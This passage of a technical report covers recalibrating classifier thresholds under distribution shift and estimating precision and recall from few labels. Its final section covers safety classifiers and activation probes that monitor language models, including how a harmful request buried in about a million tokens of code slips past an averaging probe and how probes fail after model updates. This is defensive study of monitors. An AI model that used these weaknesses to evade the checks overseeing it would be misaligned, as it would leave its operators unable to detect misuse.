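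They tested this on records of visits to family doctors in Israel, using a neural network to identify a condition from a list of symptoms. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true ratios of new to old prevalence, divided by the number of conditions. When only prevalence differed, across 82 conditions, the error was 0.047 without correction, 0.034 when they corrected counts of labels, and 0.012 when they corrected average probabilities.

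In another test, source records for eight respiratory conditions were removed at rates that depended on three symptoms. This changed both the prevalence of each condition and the symptoms within it. The error was 0.31 without correction, 0.18 when corrected with counts and 0.22 when corrected with average probabilities. Dividing the patients into five clusters with similar symptoms and correcting with average probabilities separately in each cluster lowered the error to 0.12.

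The clusters help if, within each cluster, the shift changes only how common each condition is and not what patients with that condition look like. This holds, for example, if a disease has several subtypes and only their proportions change. Smaller clusters make this more plausible, but they contain fewer patients, so the estimates are noisier.

### Checks that need no labels

If the class-conditional distributions are fixed, some blend of them must reproduce the new histogram. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a test:

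1. Find the blend of source positives and negatives that comes closest to the new scores, and record the remaining distance. One option is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
2. Estimate the new prevalence, and draw many artificial datasets from smoothed source distributions blended at that prevalence.
3. Repeat the first step on each artificial dataset. If few of them fit as badly as the real data, reject the assumption.

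This test would catch the change in the running example's full new dataset, where prevalence is 2% and the negatives' scores have risen by 0.5. The corrected flagged share gives an estimated prevalence of 7.3% and an estimated precision of 0.74 at the threshold of 2, while the true precision is 0.20. A blend with 7.3% positives would put 46% of the items below a score of 0, but only 30% of the new items score that low. A blend with enough positives to match the 30% would put far too many items at high scores.

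*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes a check based on the AUC. We can compute an implied AUC from any set of scores and any calibration curve, without labels. Each item counts toward the positives' score distribution with a weight equal to its probability of being positive, and toward the negatives' with the remaining weight. Under label shift, correcting the odds for the new prevalence leaves the implied AUC the same as on the source dataset, so if the implied AUC changes, the shift is not label shift.

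Tasche's example resembles credit ratings, with 17 possible scores and defaults as the positive class. The prevalence is 1% in the source data and known to be 5% in the new data, where the scores are also much more spread out. After the odds correction, the average probability is 6% instead of 5%, and the implied AUC is 0.930 instead of 0.802. Both discrepancies are signs that no mixture of the source distributions produces the new scores.

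Even a known prevalence does not determine the new calibration curve. Tasche tried eight ways of recalibrating to a prevalence of 5%. The seven that reached or nearly reached it implied AUCs between 0.80 and 0.95, and their curves differed greatly in steepness. A user who believes that the classifier ranks items as well as before can choose a curve that keeps the source AUC, but this is another assumption carried over from the source data, and the new scores cannot confirm it.

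### What the checks cannot detect

A histogram can match a blend of the source distributions even when the score distributions within each class have changed. Vaz and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the new negatives have the same score distribution as positives. A blend of 100% positives then fits perfectly, whatever the true prevalence. In their simulations, the test detected most changes in the negatives' distribution but lost its power near this extreme case.

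A less extreme version could easily happen to a pedestrian detector. Suppose 2% of the image patches in the new city show pedestrians, and another 2% show statues that receive the same scores as pedestrians. The histogram is the same as it would be at a prevalence of 4%, so the blend test passes and the implied AUC is unchanged. At the threshold of 2, the estimated precision is 0.61, but half of the estimated 4% are statues, so the true precision is 0.30.

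The AUC check reduces the whole histogram to one number, so it can also miss misfits that the blend test would find. The blend test can reject label shift without showing what happened instead. The calibration curve fits any histogram, so it has no comparable test.

Labels from the new dataset can help identify the kind of shift when the scores alone cannot. Wu and Resnick propose labeling a sample from one later dataset, checking which property stayed the same, and assuming that the same property is stable in similar datasets. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) covers cases where the user already has a candidate correction, perhaps from a regulator, and labels arrive one at a time. The method can confirm that the correction is consistent with the labels so far, but it does not measure how large the shift is.

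### A shift that leaves the scores unchanged

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a precision guarantee when the data change. They studied systems that give an answer only if its score is above a threshold and otherwise abstain. A positive is a correct answer, and coverage is the share of requests answered. They used a statistical test on labeled data to certify thresholds for a precision of at least 0.90.

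For the shift experiments, they used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that they match none of the tasks the assistant can do. Priye and colleagues raised the share of such requests to 30% and compared three policies:

| Policy | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 0.753 | not given |
| Reweighting with the true change in the out-of-scope share | 0.935 | 0.455 |
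| Reweighting with an estimate of the change | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting means resampling the old labeled requests to match the new mix and then resetting the threshold. When the resampling used the true change in the mix, reweighting restored the guarantee, but the system answered fewer than half of the requests. When it used an estimate of that change from a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones, the system answered more requests but missed the required precision.

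They also changed the outcomes without changing the requests, by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors. The scores and other features stayed the same, so reweighting had nothing to correct, and the blend and AUC checks would pass too. At 5% severity, new labels restored a precision of 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, the system could not certify any threshold, even with new labels, and abstained on every request. If about a tenth of the confident answers are wrong, hardly any threshold can reach a precision of 0.90, and certification requires a margin above that.

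Priye and colleagues then tried to detect such a change by labeling 5% of the requests as they came in. At a severity of 2.5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. The experiment used artificial shifts on one dataset, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. But the system had answered many requests at the old threshold before most alarms could have sounded.

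## How many labels does a trustworthy recalibration need?

The number of labels needed depends on their purpose. Four or five can show which curve in a mixture fit belongs to the positives. About 30 labeled flags, all correct, can certify that the classifier meets a precision requirement without any assumption about the curves, but certifying recall can take more than a thousand labels when positives are rare. The labels have to come from the new dataset, because labels from the original data can't show how the positives' scores have changed.

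### What a few labels add to a mixture fit

Very few labels are enough to show which fitted curve belongs to the positives. Suppose unlimited unlabeled scores have given us both curves exactly, and the classes are equally common, with normal curves 2.5 standard deviations apart. If we label one random item and choose the assignment that fits it better, we swap the classes about 11% of the time. With four labels, the chance is 0.6%.

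Shanmugam and colleagues prove a similar result for an algorithm that learns the curves from unlabeled items and uses labels only to identify which curve belongs to which class. For two equally common, normally distributed classes, their upper bound on the error has one part that shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabeled items and another that shrinks exponentially with the number of labels.

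Without labels, people usually assume that the distribution with higher scores belongs to the positives, which fails if the classifier ranks items backwards. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates a language model that judges each item several times and accepts true negatives more often than true positives. The true prevalence was 30%, but the unlabeled fit overestimated it by 30 points on average, toward the 70% it would give if the classes were swapped. Labeling 10% of the items removed the bias and raised the AUC from 0.27 to 0.72. When the model ranked items in the right direction, the labels did not improve the ranking, but they did correct the prevalence estimate, which had been 21 points too high without labels when the classes were poorly separated.

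Labels can also reveal that a curve has the wrong shape. In the earlier example where the negatives had a thicker tail than the fitted normal curve, precision at the threshold of 3.43 was 0.58 instead of 0.80. If we label 40 random items above the threshold, we should find about 32 positives with a correct fit and about 23 with the thicker tail. With a correct fit, only about one in a thousand such samples would contain 23 or fewer positives. Comparing these labels with the fit's prediction is better than just adding them to the likelihood, where the 9,960 unlabeled items would probably outweigh them.

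### Fitting several classifiers at once

Shanmugam and colleagues' Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME) gets more out of the unlabeled items by using several classifiers for the same task. The earlier comparison with SPE used a version that handles one classifier at a time. The full method treats each item as a point whose coordinates are its scores from all the classifiers, and fits the two classes' densities with small bumps and EM as before. When one classifier's score leaves an item's class in doubt, the other classifiers' scores may make it clear.

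Like SPE, SSME then fills in the missing labels at random and averages its estimates over 500 such draws. It does not assume that the classifiers make independent mistakes. In the tests, the average correlation between their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.93.

The tests used the three datasets from that comparison, plus news articles and sentence pairs, with four to nine classifiers per task. With 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled items, SSME's accuracy estimates on the two-class tasks were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. SPE's errors were between 11 and 15 points. Across all the measures, estimates from the labels alone had 5.1 times as much error as SSME's.

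The table gives the average error in accuracy, in percentage points, with 20, 50 and 100 labels. Bayesian calibration, the strongest competing method on most of these tasks, uses the labels to correct each classifier's probabilities and then applies the correction to the unlabeled items.

| Task | Labels alone | Bayesian calibration | SSME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical outcome | 5.2 / 2.9 / 2.1 | 2.8 / 2.1 / 1.2 | 0.7 / 0.8 / 0.8 |
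| Return to the emergency department | 5.1 / 2.0 / 1.4 | 4.4 / 2.5 / 1.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.6 |
| Hospital admission | 7.3 / 5.4 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 1.9 / 2.0 / 1.5 |
| Coronavirus inhibition | 6.1 / 3.2 / 2.0 | 2.3 / 1.7 / 1.4 | 2.3 / 2.4 / 2.4 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 / 4.0 / 2.4 | 5.3 / 4.6 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 2.2 / 2.1 |

SSME's error hardly changes with more labels, while the error from using the labels alone keeps falling. Shanmugam and colleagues found that SSME's advantage over the labels alone fell from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100. On the molecules, using 100 labels alone was already more accurate than SSME. SSME's remaining error is mostly bias from the fitted densities, and 100 labels among 1,000 unlabeled items do little to correct it.

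Accuracy can also be high for a poor classifier when positives are rare. Only 3% of patients returned to the emergency department, and every classifier was 97.7% accurate on that task, though none had an AUC above 0.60. The area under the precision-recall curve is closer to what a threshold depends on, and SSME estimated it less well than accuracy. SSME's average error was 8.5 points with 20 labels, compared with 10.2 for the next best method. On the molecules, its error was about 21 points with either 20 or 100 labels, while the error from using the labels alone fell from 22 to 12.

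The results also depend on the setup. On the toxic comments, the error in accuracy was 4.7 points with two classifiers and 2.2 with all seven, so someone with a single classifier should expect a larger error. With 50 labels, the error was 2.2 points under the rule Shanmugam and colleagues chose for the width of the bumps and 6.5 under another standard rule. They also made sure that each labeled sample contained at least one item of each class, but at 3% prevalence, 20 random labels would include no positive more than half the time.

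Most importantly for recalibration, the labeled and unlabeled items came from the same distribution, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave shift to future work. A user can meet that condition by labeling random items from the new dataset. But SSME also starts from the classifiers' own probabilities, which a shift can distort. When Shanmugam and colleagues deliberately made those probabilities overconfident, SSME still did better on most measures than averaging the classifiers' scores, but they did not test it on data that had actually shifted.

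### Certifying precision by checking flags

SSME's estimate comes with no guarantee. We can get one without modeling the scores by fixing a threshold, labeling a random sample of the items it flags, and counting the errors. If the true precision were only 0.90, the chance that 29 sampled flags were all correct would be 0.90²⁹, or 4.7%. So if all 29 are correct, we can say with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.90. With 28, the chance would be 5.2%, just over the 5% limit.

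The sample has to be larger if it contains errors, with 46 labels required for one error and 61 for two. The user must fix the sample size in advance, because continuing to label until the results look good would invalidate the guarantee.

A threshold that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true precision is 0.95, all 29 flags will be correct only 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of certifying 0.90 in that case, we need about 180 labels and can accept up to 11 errors. Certification therefore takes few labels only when the true precision is well above the requirement.

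None of these numbers depends on prevalence or dataset size, because the classifier has already separated out the flagged items. In the running example's new dataset, the threshold of 3.43 flags about 84 of 10,000 items. Someone who needs the precision for only those 10,000 items can check every flagged item and calculate it exactly.

Zeighami and colleagues test thresholds from the highest down and save labels by labeling flagged items at each one only until they can tell whether it passes. Those labels also count toward every lower threshold. Their test accounts for how little the labels vary when nearly every flag is correct, so it can certify good thresholds with fewer labels than a worst-case bound would need. At the same labeling budget, they reached up to 118% higher recall under a precision requirement than an earlier method, SUPG.

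### Why recall costs more

The same arithmetic applies to recall. If 29 randomly chosen positives all score above the threshold, recall is at least 0.90 with 95% confidence. We can't take these positives from the flagged items, because those all score above the threshold by definition. If we label random items instead, at 2% prevalence we need about 1,450 labels on average to find 29 positives, and about 1,900 to be 95% sure of finding that many.

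Even then, the certified threshold is lower than necessary. With 29 positives, the rule sets it at their lowest score, which is typically about 0.97 in the running example's new dataset, although a threshold of 1.72 gives a recall of 0.90. With 100 positives, the rule can use the fifth lowest score.

| Labeled positives | Random labels needed on average | Typical threshold | Negatives flagged, out of 9,800 |
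|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1,450 | 0.97 | 3,130 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.35 | 1,940 |
| Exact curve known | none | 1.72 | 1,090 |

With few labels, the user pays in false alarms. With many, the user ends up labeling half of the dataset.

Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a dataset contains few positives, no method can guarantee recall and remain useful. If only 10 of 10,000 items are positive, missing two brings recall below 0.90. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of two positives among the low-scoring items, we would have to label about 78% of those items. Their method therefore offers a weaker recall guarantee that should hold on realistic data but not in the worst case.

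### Sampling by score range

A random sample spends most of its labels on items that are obviously negative. We can instead divide the scores into ranges, label some items from each, and correct for the uneven sampling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) gives the standard formula, which applies to the share of positives as well as to average ratings:

estimated prevalence = Σ over ranges (share of all items in the range) × (share of positives among its labeled items)

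The running example's new dataset divides as follows:

| Score | Items | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 6,781 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 2,396 | 27 |
| 2 to 3 | 662 | 68 |
| Above 3 | 161 | 100 |

With 400 labels, we could choose items at random or take 100 from each range. The next table compares the standard errors of the resulting estimates.

| | 400 random labels | 100 labels from each range |
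|---|---|---|
| Positives we expect to find | 8 | 74 |
| Error in the number of positives (truly 200) | 69 | 36 |
| Error in precision at a threshold of 2 (truly 0.20) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Error in recall at a threshold of 2 (truly 0.84) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Taking 100 labels from each score range estimates precision about as well as a random sample nine times as large, but it doesn't improve the estimate of recall. Recall depends on the 32 positives below the threshold, which are scattered among 9,177 items, and this method puts fewer labels there than a random sample does. If we put about 360 of the 400 labels below the threshold, concentrating on scores from 1 to 2, the error in recall falls to 0.10. A random sample would need a little over 600 labels to match that.

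The gain is larger when nearly all the positives score high. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates a search for rare paragraphs about wages with a classifier whose recall is 0.95. Taking 60 items from each tenth of the score range cut the spread of the recall estimates over 1,000 trials from 0.034 to 0.014.

Real projects can still run short of positives. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers tested a scanner that looks for rule violations in records of AI agents at work. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark but struggled to find 100 real violations, so their confidence intervals for the scanner's recall were wide.

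#### Sampling by individual scores

Kang and colleagues give every item its own chance of selection instead of using ranges. They weight each label by the item's chance of selection in a uniform sample divided by its actual chance. An item that was five times as likely to be chosen as another counts one fifth as much. Recall is then the total weight of the labeled positives above the threshold divided by the total weight of all labeled positives.

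If the scores are true probabilities, the best way to choose items to label is to sample them in proportion to the square root of their probability of being positive. An item with a probability of 0.16 is then twice as likely to be chosen as one with a probability of 0.04. Kang and colleagues show that sampling in proportion to the probability itself is usually no better than uniform sampling, because the few positives with low scores get very large weights.

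They also mix in 10% uniform sampling, so no label can count more than ten times as much as it would in a uniform sample. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) explains why this is needed. If the classifier gives low scores to a whole group of positives, a sample based only on scores will miss the group, and the estimated recall will be too high. This is likely after a shift, when the scores are least reliable.

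To meet a precision requirement, Kang and colleagues split the labels in two. The first half gives an upper limit on the number of positives. For example, if the dataset has at most 260 positives and precision must be 0.80, no acceptable threshold can flag more than 325 items, so they use the second half only on the 325 highest-scoring items.

The weights do not bias the estimates, but they make the uncertainty harder to calculate. SUPG, the method of Kang and colleagues, uses a normal approximation, which is accurate only for large samples. Zeighami and colleagues found cases where SUPG missed its requirement more than 75% of the time, although the user had allowed a failure rate of 10%.

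Score ranges and individual weights can also be combined. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, sample by score within each range and then combine the ranges by size. They estimated how often a classifier is wrong, which is a simpler quantity than recall. On handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate as about 900 random ones. On tumor data, sampling by score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, and adding ranges raised this to 1.65. On another set of digits, however, sampling by score alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 2.2 for the combination.

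### What unlabeled data cannot certify

All these methods need labels from the new data. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that no amount of unlabeled data can replace these labels if the shift can be of any kind. They study classifiers that return a list of plausible classes for each item, using a separate threshold for each class. Within every class, the list must contain the true class at least 90% of the time, which is a recall requirement for each class.

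Their proof compares two possible versions of the new data, with the same items and the same source dataset. In only one version, a group of low-scoring items belongs to a given class, which therefore needs a lower threshold. A rule that uses no labels produces the same lists in both versions, so to be safe it must include the class for those items even when the class is wrong. The earlier example with three groups of scores has the same difficulty.

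A rule that always lists every class would satisfy the requirement without any labels, so the real cost is that of keeping the lists short. Han and colleagues measure this by how close each threshold is to the ideal one. They prove that the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

K × log K / ε²

where K is the number of classes and ε is the allowed error in the thresholds. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of classes takes somewhat more than twice as many. A simple procedure based on the same binomial calculation as above achieves this rate, so the bound can't be improved much. It applies when the user fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

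Each class needs more labels when the guarantee must cover many classes at once. With 60 classes and 95% confidence across all of them, each class needs at least 74 labels before it can have a useful threshold, compared with 29 for a single test. Covering rare classes takes even more labels if the items are chosen at random. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, a random sample of 345 × 91 items still left 59% of the classes without a useful threshold.

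Han and colleagues also tested source thresholds on real shifts. They compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, setting both on labeled source data to reach 90% recall.

| Source and new data | Overall recall, shared / separate | Worst class, shared / separate | Average list length, shared / separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 3.9 / 4.7 |
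| Human actions, different dataset | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Small photographs, corrupted | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.67 | 2.6 / 3.6 |
| Sketches to photographs | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 4.9 / 13.9 |

In the last row, overall recall is well above the requirement, but one class has a recall of 0.46. Separate thresholds helped the worst class in three of the four cases, but there was no way to predict from the source data when they would.

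Han and colleagues then set thresholds from new labels on the first of these shifts. Measured by recall in the weakest tenth of classes, ordinary per-class thresholds did worse than the source thresholds with 19 labels per class and overtook them at about 42. Thresholds with the joint guarantee needed 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. They produced lists 4.4 times as long as ordinary thresholds did with 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as long with 149.

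This is a worst-case result. If the user knows that only prevalence has changed, the source thresholds still guarantee recall and no new labels are needed. Recalibration can fail even with labels. Priye and colleagues found that no threshold on their corrupted data could reach a precision of 0.90.

### Controlling the error rate among automatic labels

Labeled items can also provide a sample of the model's mistakes to compare new items with. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, use this idea to decide which of a model's automatic labels to accept without human review. In this report's terms, a positive is a correct automatic label, flagging means accepting a label, and the requirement is a limit on the share of accepted labels that are wrong.

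Their method, Conformal Labeling, starts with a small labeled set in which the model's mistakes are known. For each new item, it computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of known mistakes in which the model was at least as confident. Then it ranks the new items by confidence and accepts the longest list for which

m × [(n₀ + 1) / (n + 1)] × p / j ≤ permitted error rate

Here m is the number of new items, n the number of labeled items, n₀ the number of mistakes among them, j the length of the list, and p the p-value of its last item. The product that is divided by j is an estimate of the number of wrong labels on the list. The known mistakes serve the same purpose as decoys in proteomics.

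Suppose the model makes 267 mistakes on 1,000 labeled items, there are 10,000 new items, and the permitted error rate is 10%. A list of the 6,500 most confident new items is acceptable if at most 24% of the known mistakes were at least as confident as the least confident item on the list.

Huang and colleagues tested Conformal Labeling on ImageNet photographs with a network that gets 27% of them wrong. With 1,000 labels and an error limit of 10%, the method accepted 65% of the automatic labels, and 9.8% of those were wrong. Accepting every label with a confidence of at least 90% gave an error rate of 3.9%, but it accepted only 67% of the correct labels, compared with 80% for Conformal Labeling.

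The guarantee assumes that the labeled and new items come from the same distribution. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by setting the method up on ordinary photographs and applying it to artificially brightened ones.

| Severity of brightening | Model accuracy | Errors among accepted labels, limit 5% | Errors among accepted labels, limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
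| 1 | 69.0% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 5.6% | 11.8% |

The method is described as robust to moderate shift, but it misses the requirement by a small margin at every severity, so the failure is systematic.

The breach could have been much larger. At the highest severity, the share of wrong labels rose from 27% to 47%. If the confidence distribution of the wrong labels had stayed the same, the error rate among accepted labels would have reached about 18%. It stayed below 12%, so the model must have become less confident in its mistakes as the images got brighter. A shift that leaves the model just as confident in its mistakes would cause a larger breach. This test covers only one kind of corruption and one network.

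Even without a shift, the limit holds only on average over many uses. On a set of multiple-choice questions with a limit of 10%, the error rate exceeded the limit in 48% of runs with 1,000 labels. In nine runs out of ten, it was at most 11.4% with 1,000 labels and at most 21.4% with only 10. To be confident about one particular list, the user can check a random sample of the accepted labels with the binomial test. A list made with a 10% limit is likely to have a precision close to 0.90, so it would rarely pass a test for 0.90. If the user sets the limit at 5% instead, about 180 checks give a good chance of certifying a precision of 0.90.

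## What changes when the detector is a language model or a probe inside one?

AI companies and online platforms run classifiers to find harmful or false text that models produce, and requests for such text. Some are safety classifiers trained for the job. Others are general language models used as judges, prompted to decide whether a text breaks a rule and often to give a score. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input another model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

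The methods in the earlier sections are harder to apply to language models and probes. Their scores can bunch at a few values, so no smooth curve fits them. Positives can be rarer than one in a thousand. Positives in deployment may also look unlike any that people have labeled, in which case we can't reuse the score distribution of positives from the source dataset.

### Rare positives and the number of alerts

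Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 80 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 80 / 1,080, or about 7%. Raising it to 50% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of 0.008%.

A common remedy is to send the alerts to a second classifier that takes more compute to run. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 72 true and 50 false alerts remain, and precision is 59%. The gain is smaller if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

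Developers often report recall at a false-positive limit much looser than 0.1%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe found 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a language model that reads the text. At a million harmless conversations a day, a 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alerts. But the harmless conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer.

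A false positive rate depends on which negatives are in the data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. If such questions grew from 1% to 5% of otherwise ordinary traffic, the overall false positive rate would rise from 0.76% to 1.0%, even if neither group's scores changed.

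### Scores that take only a few values

When we ask a language model for a probability, it tends to give a round number. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had three models score 39,935 public emails for phishing and spam. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o returned 10. BERT, a small, older model they trained for the task, returned 1,176.

They first chose thresholds on validation data for a false positive rate of at most 1%. On the test emails, the rate was 0.8% for BERT, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Claude. Tied scores are the likely cause of the rates above 1%. If many legitimate emails share the score at the 99th percentile, a threshold that flags that score flags all of them.

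They then reset each threshold on 2,000 other legitimate emails. For a 1% limit on the false positive rate, at most 19 of these emails may score at or above the threshold. The table shows recall on the test emails, with the actual false positive rate in brackets.

| Permitted false positive rate | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 (0.1%) | 0.040 (0.0%) | 0.564 (0.1%) |
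| 0.5% | 0.992 (0.3%) | 0.729 (0.2%) | 0.564 (0.1%) |
| 1% | 0.995 (0.6%) | 0.875 (0.8%) | 0.564 (0.1%) |
| 5% | 0.999 (5.2%) | 0.875 (0.8%) | 0.887 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 1.000 (9.7%) | 0.970 (6.0%) | 0.953 (6.7%) |

No threshold on GPT-4o's scores gives a false positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so a user who permits 1% has to use the threshold at 0.1%, where recall is 0.564. Fitting a calibration curve to the scores doesn't help, because emails with the same score still have the same score after calibration. Averaging three randomized GPT-4o runs gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 0.732 at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 0.800, but 17% of the decisions then depended on the random draw.

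The recall figures may be too high, because a simple classifier could identify an email's collection from its text 97.7% of the time. Coarse scores also occur outside email. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked nine models yes-or-no questions from three datasets and found that the models' stated confidence gave only 1 to 13 usable thresholds, even when it ranked the answers well. Asking ten sub-questions and combining the answers gave up to 282 thresholds, but this takes ten calls and some labels, and it made the ranking worse for some strong models.

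Tied scores also break SPE, because a fitted curve can collapse onto a value that thousands of items share, such as 0.05, and treat those items as a separate class. Giving each of the 11 scores its own probability within each class avoids this, but without labels it leaves precision and recall undetermined, as in the earlier example with three groups of scores. Correcting the flagged share still works with tied scores.

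Safety classifiers that give finer scores can still crowd them near 0 and 1. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often such classifiers are wrong with more than 90% confidence. It finds that Qwen3Guard ranks unsafe text well but makes many more of these errors than a competing classifier built on a different kind of model. Converting the scores to log odds does not separate tied scores, and it turns scores of exactly 0 or 1 into negative or positive infinity.

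### Thresholds carried over to new text

Detectors of AI-written text are a convenient test case because negatives are easy to collect, since people wrote nearly everything published before language models became common. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight such detectors on 2,000 human texts to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. On another benchmark, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%.

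Text length alone can shift a detector's scores. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) gave a rate of 29% on 10-token texts for a detector called Binoculars. The rate was 1% for a detector based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. Setting a separate threshold for each length on human text brought the average back to 5.0%, but no detector reached 80% recall at any length up to 200 tokens.

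Resetting a threshold doesn't help if the two classes' scores overlap too much. *CrisisFake* (2026) reset thresholds to a 5% false positive rate on human posts about disasters. The best recall across fourteen detector setups was 3.6%, at an actual false positive rate of 5.5%, which is worse than flagging posts at random.

The largest of these studies, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million web pages. It set its main detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text, then ran the detector on pages collected before 2022 and counted every flag as false. The false positive rate was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. To check that humans had written the flagged pages, the study also ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. That detector flagged two, and neither was among the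 1,593 that the main detector had flagged.

Old pages contain no AI-written text, so Visokay and colleagues had to estimate recall from benchmarks. For English, recall ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. They excluded one benchmark that overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the pooled recall on fully AI-written English text from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the prevalence estimate by about a fifth. After correcting for false positives and false negatives separately by language and type of page, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% accounts for disagreement between benchmarks, but the benchmarks may not resemble the AI text now on the web.

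### A new model under the same probe

A probe's input can change even when users send the same prompts, because developers replace the model it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models, and tested two of those updates on two prompt collections, for a total of 18 cases.

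The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In the case where it fell, recall dropped from 0.738 to 0.365, and the AUROC again barely changed. The largest increases came from replacing a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained to follow instructions. In a second group of nine updates, mostly between versions already trained that way, the rate changed at least twofold in three. The two groups also used different prompts and formats, so the kind of update may not be the only reason for the difference.

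Probe scores are distributed smoothly enough for simple fitted curves to be useful. Shire and Kim's check rescores the stored harmless prompts after the update, fits a normal distribution using the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and compares the fraction above the threshold with the fraction before the update. Across many layers of the first group's models, it flagged 92% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved and passed 90% of the rest. A check based on the AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

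They then reset the thresholds on the stored prompts, which needed no new labels. This brought the false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% limit in the first group. Recall ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, depending on how well the old probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in the new model. It could not have been estimated from the harmless prompts alone.

Matching ranks on live traffic was less reliable. It worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, but when the share rose to 5%, the matched threshold was too high. The false positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the limit, and recall fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. Stored prompts avoid this problem because the same prompts are scored before and after the update, but they can go out of date as users change what they ask.

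### Positives unlike the labeled ones

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on conversations with several turns and on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made long attacks by inserting a harmful request into a large body of code. The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
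|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages over the whole prompt, so a 1,000-token request inside 900,000 tokens of code contributes about 0.1% of the score. Its false positive rate on long prompts was only 0.5%, so someone who monitored only flags would see nothing wrong. The probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens is instead prone to false positives, because a long prompt gives harmless tokens many more chances to score high.

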